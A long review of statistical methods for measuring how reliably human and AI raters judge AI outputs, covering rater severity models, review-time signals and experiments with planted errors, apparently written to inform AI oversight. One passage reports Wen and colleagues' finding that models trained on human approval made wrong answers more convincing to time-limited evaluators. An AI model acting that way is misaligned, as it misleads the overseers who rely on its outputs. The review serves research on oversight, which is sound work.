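Suppose one rater gives 50 summaries an average score of 5, and another gives 50 different summaries an average score of 4. The second rater may be stricter, or may have had worse summaries. The model cannot distinguish these explanations, because adding one logit to both the second rater's severity and the quality of each of those 50 summaries leaves every probability unchanged.

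If both raters also score ten of the same summaries, the gap between their scores on those ten estimates how much they differ in severity. The link can be indirect, through a third rater who scores some of each rater's summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output, but warn that this is not enough if separate groups of raters never score the same outputs.

When raters score the same items, their scores show how strict they are relative to each other, but not which of them is right. Analysts often set the average severity to zero, so a rater with severity 0 is as strict as the panel's average. As with approve-or-reject verdicts, the scores alone cannot reveal a flaw that the whole panel overlooks.

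### Strictness and skill

Raters who are equally severe can also differ in how well they judge. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (Wang, Wu and Qiu, 2025) points out that in the basic many-facet model, a rater's severity depends on the overall pass rate. A rater who passes the better half of the students would get the same severity as one who passes half of them at random. The model assumes that both raters are more likely to pass better students.

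Some extended versions therefore give each rater a discrimination, which measures how sharply that rater's scores rise with quality. Wang and colleagues combine discrimination and severity into a single measure of how much a rater's chance of passing someone depends on that person's ability. When they applied it to essay marking, raters did best on essays about family and worst on those about sport. Students wrote these essays, but the result suggests that a rater's skill on one kind of AI output may not carry over to another.

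The *hierarchical rater model* instead assumes that each piece of work has a true category on each criterion, such as "pass", which raters perceive imperfectly. In one version, each rater has a slope for how well they detect the true category and a cut-off for how much evidence they need before giving a higher score. These are close to the *d*′ and leaning of signal detection theory. A second level of the model, usually an IRT model, connects the true categories to the ability of the person who did the work.

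If 100 people mark one essay, the basic many-facet model treats their marks as 100 separate pieces of evidence about the writer, so its estimate of the writer becomes very precise. In the hierarchical model, the marks mostly establish what that essay deserved, which is limited evidence about the writer. The hierarchical model is more sensible for evaluating an AI system, because many opinions on one answer cannot replace a sample of the system's other answers.

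Raters may also change during a session. In the simplest case, called *drift*, severity gradually rises or falls. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, model two other changes. One is a contrast with the previous case:

expected shift in severity = *r* × quality of the previous case

Each rater has their own value of *r*. If it is 0.3 and the previous output was two logits better than average, the rater is 0.6 logits stricter on the next one, which cuts the odds of each higher score by 45%. The second change is in discrimination, which follows a smooth curve over the session and might rise while raters warm up and fall when they tire. Mignemi and colleagues applied the model to a smell test and to assessments of health professionals, not to AI oversight. It requires a record of the order in which each rater saw the cases.

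Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% late in it. They may have become more lenient, or they may have stopped reading closely enough to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands early on and only their leniency changed, signal detection theory predicts that this rate would fall to about 0.5%. If the rate instead stayed at 3%, their discrimination must have fallen. A break might help in that case, whereas more lenient testers might need a reminder of what is at stake.

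### Adjusting the scores of AI-written summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the many-facet model on data that OpenAI released from a study of summarisation. The data contain 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, or "policies". Most were language models trained in different ways, but one was human writers and another was the first three sentences of each article.

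At least two people rated 371 of the summaries. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and large gaps between ratings lower it more than small ones.

These kappa values are low, although raters gave identical accuracy scores 68.5% of the time. Both figures make sense because most raters gave a lot of 7s. Two people who give nearly everything a 7 will often agree by chance, and kappa corrects for chance agreement. The ratings alone don't show whether the summaries were really that good or the raters couldn't tell them apart.

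Most raters had severities near zero. Three were consistently lenient, and three others, including Rater 10, were mostly severe. Rater 10 also had very widely spaced thresholds for many sources, which indicates a strong preference for the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest an organisation could flag the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure and retrain them. That rule would flag people in any large pool, even a good one. A rater who gives fewer 7s than everyone else may be reading the most carefully, so someone should check the rater's work before deciding it needs correcting.

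The adjustment changed which summaries ranked highest. On raw averages, T5 scored highest among the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. In the many-facet analysis, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers. Models with no training in summarisation ranked near the bottom in both analyses.

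Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking was misleading because some sources had lenient raters and others had harsh ones. But they did not check the adjusted scores against an independent measure of quality, such as a count of the false statements in each summary, so the adjusted ranking may be better or worse than the raw one.

The explanation is also open to doubt because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each source because they could not estimate a single model covering them all. Separate models can have different zero points, which could move a source up or down the ranking even if its summaries were no better or worse. Many summaries had only one rater, which makes the estimates noisier. The researchers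 describe the work as a proof of concept, which seems right. The method is more likely to help where strict and lenient raters have scored different systems and enough shared outputs link their ratings.

### What remains after the adjustment

Once the model has estimated quality, severity and the other terms, it predicts the score that each rater should give. A large gap between the predicted and actual scores may be a sign that the output was hard to judge. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, call the average gap *residual hardness*:

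residual hardness = average of |score given − score expected|

Each summary gets a residual hardness value for each criterion. If the model predicts scores of 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 for three raters who give 5, 2 and 4, the gaps are 0.8, 1.8 and 0, and the residual hardness is their average, 0.87.

Cong and colleagues used 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had produced from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored them from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency (whether the article supports the summary's claims), fluency and relevance. The researchers then had 17 small AI models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, score the same summaries. They fitted one many-facet model to the human scores and another to the AI scores.

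People and AI judges agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.372 between their quality estimates for whole summaries. They agreed less about residual hardness, with a correlation of 0.283 for whole summaries and 0.145 when each criterion was treated separately. An average of eight gaps is a noisy measure of hardness, which lowers the correlation.

The gap remained even with better judges. When Cong and colleagues compared the three experts with the seven largest AI judges, the rank correlation rose to 0.688 for quality but was only 0.092 for hardness on each criterion.

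The table gives the share of summaries on each criterion whose residual hardness was above the group's overall median.

| Criterion | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The AI judges' scores fitted the model worst on consistency, and people's scores fitted it worst on coherence. Cong and colleagues suggest that AI judges may struggle with consistency because it requires checking facts against the article, while people's standards for coherence may vary more.

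Cong and colleagues warn against treating residual hardness as a difficulty parameter, so the table is not a reliable ranking of judging difficulty. A large gap may reflect disagreement between raters, a poorly fitting model or something about the summary that the model leaves out.

For example, a fluent, coherent and relevant summary might contain an obvious falsehood, so every rater gives it 5 on those three criteria and 1 on consistency. Because the model has only one quality estimate for the summary, it predicts a consistency score much higher than 1. Residual hardness is therefore large, even though the item was easy to judge.

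A hard summary can also look easy. If a falsehood fools every rater, they all give the summary high scores on all four criteria. The model predicts high scores too, so the gaps between predicted and actual scores are small. Residual hardness therefore misses the shared errors that matter most for oversight.

Cong and colleagues checked how much residual hardness reflects disagreement. Among people, it had rank correlations of −0.83 to −0.87 with a measure of agreement that accounts for the size of the gaps between scores. For AI judges, the correlations were weaker, from −0.37 to −0.62. Residual hardness for people is thus mostly another measure of disagreement, while for AI judges some of it may come from judges giving the same unexpected score. The table therefore does not show that people judge consistency more accurately than AI models do, because showing that would require reference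 answers.

### Model raters on a human scale

Researchers can put people and AI systems on one scale instead of fitting a separate model to each group. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) did this with 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech on ten criteria, ranging from negative sentiment to calls for genocide. The researchers fixed the estimates from the human ratings of how hateful each comment was and how hard it was to score highly on each criterion. They then placed nine AI models on the same scale, using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings.

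All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person. High scores in this study mean more hateful, so the raters with the lowest "severity" flag the most. Across a wider set of 33, more capable models tended to flag less readily, with a correlation of 0.52. The scale comes from human opinion, so these results show how models differ from people but not which is right.

The models' strictness also varied with the order of the questions and the group a comment was about, which a single severity estimate would hide. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the question order, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to flag comments. For one of them, the odds of choosing a higher category fell by almost half. In a larger set of comments, all nine models were more likely than expected to flag comments about Muslims.

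Sachdeva and Boudol also found that raters can agree closely while using a scale badly. On the violence question, the AI models had a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) of 0.758. But the thresholds for that question were out of order, as were those for dehumanisation and genocide.

On a three-point scale with thresholds of 0.5 and −0.5, the middle score is never the most likely one, and its probability peaks at 23%. Raters with these thresholds use the scale almost as a yes-or-no question. They may agree closely on when to say yes, but their middle scores reveal little about the comment.

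Human raters have this problem too. The researchers who built the collection had already merged the five answers on genocide into two because people did not use them in a consistent order. An organisation that averages overseers' scores should first check that each step up the scale corresponds to a better output. If it doesn't, merging categories may lose very little information.

### Hard to judge, or no single right answer

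All these analyses treat disagreement as something to correct or explain away. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can be a mistake. Unlike the work on essays and hate speech, the study concerns experts judging AI outputs. After practising together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, using five-point scales for eight criteria.

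Their agreement was still poor. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses, rather than from differences between raters or random error. For a single rater, it was 0.269 pooled over all eight criteria. For individual criteria, it ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the AI stated its limits and role) to 0.295 for active listening.

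Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the pooled figure to 0.525. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *n* raters is

*n* × ICC / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC)

By this formula, it would take nine similar psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.75, which is commonly considered excellent, and 32 to reach it on boundaries. But a precise average is useful only if the raters are trying to measure the same thing.

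Raters disagreed most on some of the most serious cases. For responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, scores lay about 0.60 points from the three raters' average, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but modest on a five-point scale. The two harm criteria also had low intraclass correlations, 0.161 for likelihood and 0.186 for severity of harm. This may be partly because most responses scored near the safe end and so differed little from one another. The two harm scores correlated at 0.914, which could be a halo effect, although responses that could do serious harm may also be more likely to do it.

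The raters disagreed most clearly about boundaries. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 96% of those that Rater A gave a 4. In an interview, Rater C explained that a high score required the AI to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues see these as two defensible clinical positions and doubt that more training would reconcile them.

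That is plausible, but the scoring guide may also have contributed. Under the guide, a response scoring 2 has no disclaimer and offers a diagnosis or treatment plan, while one scoring 4 clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care when needed. A response that lacks a disclaimer but avoids diagnosis and recommends a doctor fits neither description. Rater C may have scored the missing disclaimer and Rater A the sensible referral. Splitting the criterion into two questions would show how much disagreement remains.

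The scoring guide also gives reason to doubt that Rater C was consistently stricter. Rater C gave the highest scores on the two harm criteria, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as seeing the most harm, but a 5 in their guide means no foreseeable harm. If Rater C followed the guide, this rater was the strictest on boundaries and empathy but the most lenient on harm, and a many-facet model with one severity per rater would describe Rater C badly.

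*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate four sources of disagreement between raters: an item that is hard for everyone, a rater's general tendencies, a momentary lapse, and a stable difference in how a particular person interprets a particular item. Only the last means that people have different correct answers in mind.

To distinguish slips from settled views, Chew and colleagues used 500 items on which four people had judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained why. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A label that someone gave and later rejected was probably a slip, while one they stood by is more likely to be a settled view.

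On ambiguous items, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times higher than on other items. This is partly circular, because the researchers used the labels to decide which items were ambiguous. But the odds that people later rejected their own labels were about a third lower on ambiguous items. The labellers seem to have disagreed with each other without thinking they had made a mistake.

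Chew and colleagues also modelled who accepted whose labels. The standard deviation was 1.08 logits between reviewers, 0.97 between items and 0.48 between particular pairs of labeller and reviewer. They conclude that individual interpretations describe the data better than a single shared truth does. The figures seem to support this only partly, because differences between reviewers could reflect ordinary strictness, items mattered nearly as much, and the pair effect, the clearest sign of shared interpretations, was the smallest of the three. With only four people, all the estimates are uncertain. The researchers call the method evidence towards different interpretations rather than proof, since two people may also agree because they use the same shortcut.

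Asking people again can identify slips, but it cannot distinguish a defensible view from a firmly held mistake. A reviewer who wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together will probably say so again in two months. The distinction depends on whether some fact would settle the question, and a pharmacology reference could correct that reviewer. But as one of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues, "There's no blood test for a good response," and no test result would show whether an AI ought to remind every user that it is not a professional.

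Whether an organisation should adjust the scores depends on why Rater C scored boundaries low. A many-facet model that allowed severity to vary by criterion would treat those low scores as strictness and subtract it. That is reasonable if Rater C misread the guide. If Rater C was right that vulnerable users need an explicit reminder, the adjustment would remove the only warning in the data. Simple averaging has a similar problem. A 4 from Rater A and a 2 from Rater C average to 3, which the guide describes as a partial disclaimer with slightly pushy advice, although neither rater judged the response that way.

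AISI's assumption that every output has a true quality is therefore safer for some questions than for others. An overseer can be right or wrong about whether a response told the user that it came from an AI, because that is a matter of fact. But the organisation that deploys the system must decide whether the response should have done so. Once it has decided, it can measure how reliably overseers apply the rule. Until then, the probability of a correct verdict on that criterion has no clear meaning, and a reliability map should show how many raters took each view and what standard they used.

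## Timing studies: what effort reveals about difficulty

Review software can record how long an overseer spends on each item. These times are much easier to collect than measures of accuracy or agreement because they require no reference answer or second rater. If harder items take longer to judge, review times could give a first estimate of judging difficulty.

An *effort signal* is an observable trace of the work a person or AI model puts into an item. Examples include review time, the number of actions a reviewer takes, and the length of the reasoning a model writes before it answers. These signals are ambiguous. A reviewer who approves a code change after ten seconds may have found it easy, not read it, or found it baffling and given up. One who takes half an hour may have checked every line or taken a break.

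### A joint model of time and accuracy

Psychometricians often analyse time and accuracy together with Wim van der Linden's hierarchical model, which Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Quadratic Bifactor Hierarchical Model*, describe and extend. One part of it is an ordinary IRT model of whether each response is correct. The other part is a model of how long the response takes:

ln(time) = time demand of the item − speed of the person + random variation

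The random variation follows a normal distribution, and its spread can differ from item to item. If an item's time demand is ln 60, or 4.09, a person of speed 0 typically takes 60 seconds on it. A person of speed 0.5 typically takes 36 seconds, and a person of speed −0.5 typically takes 99.

Time demand is separate from difficulty. A forty-page contract with a glaring error on the last page takes a long time to review but is easy to judge. A one-line command with a subtle flaw may be hard to judge even though it takes little time to read.

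A second level of the model connects the two parts. It estimates how strongly difficulty and time demand are correlated across items, which is needed to judge whether time can measure difficulty. It also estimates how ability and speed are correlated across people. This correlation may differ between teams, because the fastest reviewers may be experts or may be people who don't read the material.

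The model assumes that, for a given person and item, response time is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Guo and colleagues report that this assumption often fails. Their version allows accuracy to rise with time and then fall. They fitted it to 1,527 students' answers to ten mathematics questions from PISA, an international school test. It fitted better than a straight-line version and showed that accuracy was highest at intermediate times. If overseers behave similarly, a very long review may be as worrying as a very short one, but these students were solving problems, not checking anyone's work.

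### Treating very fast verdicts as guesses

The effort-moderated model deals with carelessness more bluntly. Sideridis and Alahmadi (2022), in *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding*, give this version, based on the 2PL model:

P = *s* / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty))) + (1 − *s*)*g*

Here *s* is 1 if the response took longer than a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, and *g* is one divided by the number of options. A slow response follows the usual formula. A fast response to a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right whatever the person's ability, so it doesn't affect the ability estimate.

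The threshold for counting a response as a rapid guess is a judgement call. Deribo, Goldhammer and Kroehne (2022), in *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*, set it at 10% of the average time for the item, up to ten seconds. They chose this rule because it is cautious, and they accept that it misses some guesses. Sideridis and Alahmadi mention a rule that treats the fastest tenth of responses to each item as guesses. It would do so even if everyone were working hard.

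Suppose two new overseers judge the same item, with difficulty 0 and a typical time of 60 seconds. Both give the correct verdict, one after 6 seconds and the other after 120 seconds. Before the test, the best estimate of each overseer's ability is the group average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Speeds have a standard deviation of 0.5, and so does the random variation in log time. The average time is 77 seconds, because a few long reviews pull it above the typical time, and this makes the guessing threshold 7.7 seconds. The table shows each overseer's estimated ability after the verdict.

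| Model | Correct in 6 seconds | Correct in two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch model, ignoring time | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Joint model, faster people more able (correlation 0.3) | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Joint model, faster people less able (correlation −0.3) | −0.18 | 0.57 |
| Effort-moderated model | 0 | 0.41 |

The fast correct verdict is strong evidence of skill, mild evidence against it, or no evidence, depending on the model. With many items, these differences would shrink because the verdicts themselves would dominate the estimate. But an organisation that tests each overseer on only a few items could reach quite different conclusions from the same data.

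In principle, the joint model can estimate from the data whether faster people are more able. Deribo and colleagues studied a computer-skills test that German university students took either under supervision or at home. They found that different ways of treating rapid guesses led to different conclusions about how speed relates to ability, and to very different ones about how much the times improved the ability estimates. Guesses are fast and often wrong, so leaving them in can make fast people look less able than they are.

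Like a guessing floor of 0.5, a guessing chance, *g*, of one half is risky because a hurried overseer probably clicks "approve" instead of choosing at random. Deribo and colleagues cite similar behaviour in exams, where an option's position seems to influence rapid guessers more than its correctness. For oversight, *g* should therefore have two values, perhaps close to 1 for sound outputs and close to 0 for flawed ones. An organisation could estimate both with planted errors.

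A time threshold also works only if careful work takes noticeably longer than careless work. Nobody can check a forty-page contract in five seconds. But a competent engineer may need only two or three seconds to read a short command, and a reflexive click can take just as long, so no threshold can separate the two.

### How long people take to judge

The clearest evidence that people take longer on close calls comes from an experiment that set the difficulty in advance. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026), 1,854 adults in the United States looked at pairs of invented social media posts and chose which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choice is easy when one post contains a racist slur and the other contains no slur. When both contained the same slur, people had to weigh other things, such as the topic and the replies, and took about 31%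 longer than on the other pairs.

Six AI reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, judged the same pairs. Their reasoning was also longer when the slurs matched, by 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 306% for Qwen 3.5 9B, with the other four in between. An earlier study by de Varda and colleagues found a similar correspondence on logic and arithmetic problems. Critics suggested that models might have learned this from training examples in which harder problems had longer solutions. That is less likely to explain Davidson's result, because the task has no correct answer and the posts all had the same format. The models may still have learned in general to write more about ambiguous comparisons.

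For individual pairs, human decision time correlated only weakly with the length of a model's reasoning (0.15 to 0.19). When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging over random groups of the same size did not raise it, so the increase came from grouping similar cases together.

Much of the variation in response times has nothing to do with the item. Some people read slowly, and some get distracted. The features that Davidson varied explained, on their own, only about 6.6% of the variation in people's times, even after an adjustment for each person's usual pace. A single long review is therefore poor evidence that an item was hard, but the average over a few hundred reviews of similar items is much better. A reliability map can use these averages because it only needs estimates for kinds of item.

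However, a close call is not necessarily a likely mistake. Depending on the model, people and the model chose the same post in 75% to 95% of the pairs on which it reasoned least, and in 51% to 63% of the pairs on which it reasoned most. Random choice would give 50%. When they disagreed, neither was wrong, because the dilemmas had no correct answer. The participants also judged social media posts rather than AI output.

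Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, found a similar pattern among experts. Three of them independently judged whether students had shown, in a conversation with a chatbot, that they understood a mathematical idea. They agreed unanimously on 1,887 of the 2,100 decisions and split two to one on the other 213.

The median raw time was 4.1 seconds, but the longest was more than 24 hours, presumably because someone left a page open. Burleigh therefore capped each expert's times at that expert's 95th percentile, converted them to standard deviations from that expert's average, and took the median of the three experts' values for each decision. The conversion matters because one expert's typical time was 2.6 seconds and another's was 6.5.

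After this cleaning, split decisions took 0.93 standard deviations longer than unanimous ones, a large difference. The correlation between time and disagreement was only 0.323, partly because so few decisions were split. If the cleaned times followed normal distributions, the slowest tenth of decisions would contain roughly 31% of the split ones, three times as many as a random tenth but less than a third of the total. The slowest tenth would also leave out any decision that all three experts got wrong quickly and confidently.

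A median of 4.1 seconds is very short for reading a conversation of up to four turns. The experts may have read some of it before the timer started, or while scoring a different criterion. Anyone who uses review times needs to know what the timer measured.

Unusually short times can also be a sign that raters are skimming. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) asked 99 people recruited online to judge how strongly AI responses supported various claims. This task is closer to oversight, although the raters were interpreting the responses, not deciding whether they were acceptable. A typical item had 340 words, which takes about 82 seconds to read at 250 words per minute. The median rater spent 49 seconds, or 61% of the estimated reading time. Reading the whole item that fast would require a pace of about 410 words per minute, with no time to think about the answer. 71%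 of the judgements took less than the estimated reading time, and only 45% came from raters who passed both attention checks.

These raters could not click straight through, because Botas and colleagues had set a minimum time of a quarter of the reading estimate, or about 20 seconds for a typical item. The guessing rule that Deribo and colleagues used never has a threshold above ten seconds, so it would have flagged hardly anyone. A forced delay can hide inattention without preventing it, since a rater may look at something else while waiting.

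### Longer attempts by people and by AI models

People and AI models both spend more effort on harder problems, but it can be a mistake to interpret their effort in the same way. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalyses public data on people and six reasoning models that had tried to solve the same problems, and shows why. None of the problems involved checking outputs.

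The main task, H-ARC, is a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out an abstract rule and edits a grid to produce the answer. Models tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30 for the five models with enough data.

Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. Successful attempts were about 27% longer than failed ones among people, but about 24% shorter among models. The table gives the same comparison for all three tasks. INTUIT requires physical and social inferences from short stories, and Cortes requires yes-or-no judgements about relations.

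| Task and analysis | Successful human attempts | Successful model attempts |
|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| INTUIT | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Cortes, people and models analysed separately | 52% longer | 36% longer |
| Cortes, people and models analysed together | 60% longer | 39% shorter |

Only the visual task gives a clear result. On INTUIT, the human difference was small enough that it could be chance. On Cortes, the models' successful attempts were longer when Wang estimated each item's usual length from the models alone, but shorter when people and models shared one estimate per item, which came mostly from the much larger human sample. Each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

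Across all the H-ARC puzzles, people's failed attempts were about as long as their successful ones, because two tendencies cancelled out. People were quick and usually right on easy puzzles, but on any given puzzle, longer attempts were more likely to succeed. An organisation that compares only the average times of right and wrong verdicts could miss this kind of pattern and wrongly conclude that time is uninformative.

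Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79, which suggests that some people gave up early while others worked hard and still failed. When Wang accounted for the number of edits, the link between time and success fell by about half, so time was partly a measure of activity. A log of files opened and tests run could likewise show whether a reviewer who took a long time was working or away, though a reviewer who knows about the log could click around to look busy.

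Even at the same length, the models' failed attempts also contained more hedging than their successful ones on H-ARC, such as "wait" and "actually", and more repetition on Cortes. A stuck model may keep writing where a person would stop. Wang suggests that models and people may differ in how much progress they expect from further work, or in how much they value it. Training might, for example, reward features of long answers for their own sake.

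These results mean that one rule cannot cover both people and models. Suppose an organisation uses human reviewers and an AI checker, and rejects any verdict that took less than half the usual effort for that item. If reviewing resembles the visual puzzles, the rule will catch people who gave up early. But it will also reject some of the AI checker's best verdicts and keep its long, confused ones. Rejecting unusually long efforts instead might suit the AI checker but would penalise the most thorough people. Average effort may still indicate an item's difficulty in both cases, but the organisation has to test what a departure from that average means separately for people and for the AI checker.

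These results have several limitations. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang compared different models on the same puzzle rather than repeated attempts by one model. The models date from 2025 and failed most of the puzzles, with QwQ-32B solving 20 out of 400. A model that usually succeeds might show a different pattern. The human data did not identify participants, so the longer attempts may have come from more conscientious people rather than the same people trying harder.

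So the results don't show that making anyone spend longer would improve their answers. Wang proposes randomly assigning models different limits on the length of their reasoning and measuring how accuracy changes. An organisation could do the same with its reviewers by randomly varying how long they have for each item.

### A negative result with invented words

Even the correspondence across items does not always appear. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used data from Italian speakers who matched real words with invented ones of similar meaning. In one experiment, participants saw a real word and chose the closer of two invented words. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Each experiment had 60 participants and 50 items.

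The researchers gave the same items to two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with two versions of the instructions. This produced eight correlations between people's average time on an item and the length of a model's reasoning. Only one, at 0.28, was statistically significant, and only barely. If there were no real relationship, eight independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

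The study was too small to rule out a weak relationship. If the true correlation were 0.2, which is within the range Wang found on the visual puzzles, a test with 50 items would detect it less than a third of the time. There was also some sign of a link between reasoning length and human disagreement. In the second experiment, o4-mini wrote more about the items on which people were more evenly split, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.29, but DeepSeek-R1 showed no such link. An organisation that wants to use a model's reasoning length as a guide to what its reviewers find hard should therefore first check the relationship on its own items, using far more than 50.

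### Task completion time as a scale of difficulty

Time can also be used to describe a task by how long it takes a person to do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has made this a popular way to describe what these systems can do. It times software engineers on a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which each AI system succeeds on 50% of attempts. Most people find "tasks that take an engineer an hour" easier to understand than a difficulty of 1.3 logits.

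*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) links task difficulty to human completion time. The researchers fitted a 2PL model to AI systems' successes and failures on several sets of tasks to estimate each task's difficulty. For 170 tasks that METR had annotated with human completion times, they then fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time. The line explained 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. This let them estimate how long people would need for other tasks without timing anyone.

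A model of difficulty can fit well over the whole range of task lengths and still fit poorly in the middle. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between human completion time and difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. The conversion in *BRIDGE*, by contrast, implies that difficulty rises by about 3.3 units between 2 and 30 minutes.

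Equal ratios of time therefore do not mean equal steps in difficulty. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI system than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curved models predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line model on all 12 measures. The times are also approximate. METR typically had about four attempts per task and used only the successful ones, and for 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

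Neither study measures how hard it is to judge the result of a task. Checking a task may take much less time than doing it, as with a sudoku, or more, as with fact-checking an essay. Both studies also derive difficulty from AI systems' failures at the tasks, not from people's mistakes in judging the results. Using completion time as the scale for a reliability map would mean substituting the time to do a task for the time to check it, and AI failures for human misjudgments, with no evidence for either substitution.

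The method could still be useful with different data. Nguyen and Fithian note that the same analysis works for any measurable feature of a task, and they recommend plotting difficulty against that feature before relying on it. An organisation could have people check outputs with known flaws, use their verdicts to estimate how hard each output is to judge, and plot that difficulty against the time they spent. A flat stretch would show where longer checks do not correspond to harder judgements. The test outputs would need reference answers, but if the relationship held, review times could give rough estimates of difficulty for similar outputs that nobody has scored.

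## Experiments in which people judge AI outputs with known errors

Long review times and disagreement between raters can suggest that an item is hard to judge, but showing that someone judged it wrongly requires a reference answer. In a few experiments, researchers gave participants AI outputs with known errors and counted how often the participants noticed them. The researchers mostly report average accuracy, but some of their data could also show which errors people miss.

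In an influential early study from 2024, Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval and found that the models' wrong answers became more convincing to evaluators with limited time, although the models did not get better at the task. Later experiments mostly used commercial models without further training. Developers had already trained those models on human feedback, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of that training, but they show how people cope with a model's ordinary mistakes, even when they have much more time to evaluate the answers.

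### Twenty minutes of research per answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave them all the same 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts wrote or adapted the questions and verified the answers.

For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer with its supporting argument and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had generated to help them check its answer.

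Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who had accepted all of GPT-4's answers without reading them would have scored 75%.

Participants could have reached 74% accuracy without accepting every answer, for example by accepting 90% of the correct answers and catching 26% of the wrong ones. After doing their research, they raised the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. But the research still made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

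Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Many participants wrote that they had become more confident in GPT-4 because they had found nothing to contradict it. That is reasonable for someone who would recognise a contradiction, but someone without legal training may read the relevant rule of evidence without realising that it contradicts the answer.

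The list of research questions was not much help. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions listed for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Participants with the list became just as confident in wrong answers as the others did, but less confident in correct ones.

This experiment also gives a rough idea of how much items and overseers differ, and the items differed much more. Recchia and colleagues modelled the log odds that each participant gave to the correct answer. The standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants. A difference of one standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.3 for questions, but by only 1.3 for participants.

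These figures measure confidence rather than whether verdicts were correct, and they combine estimates from before and after the research. The model also had no term for whether GPT-4 was right, so part of the variation between questions is the difference between the 12 wrong answers and the 36 correct ones. Still, 106 people judged each wrong answer and the data are public, so anyone could fit a difficulty model to the final verdicts.

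### Conversations with the model

A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues had found a more encouraging result, that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

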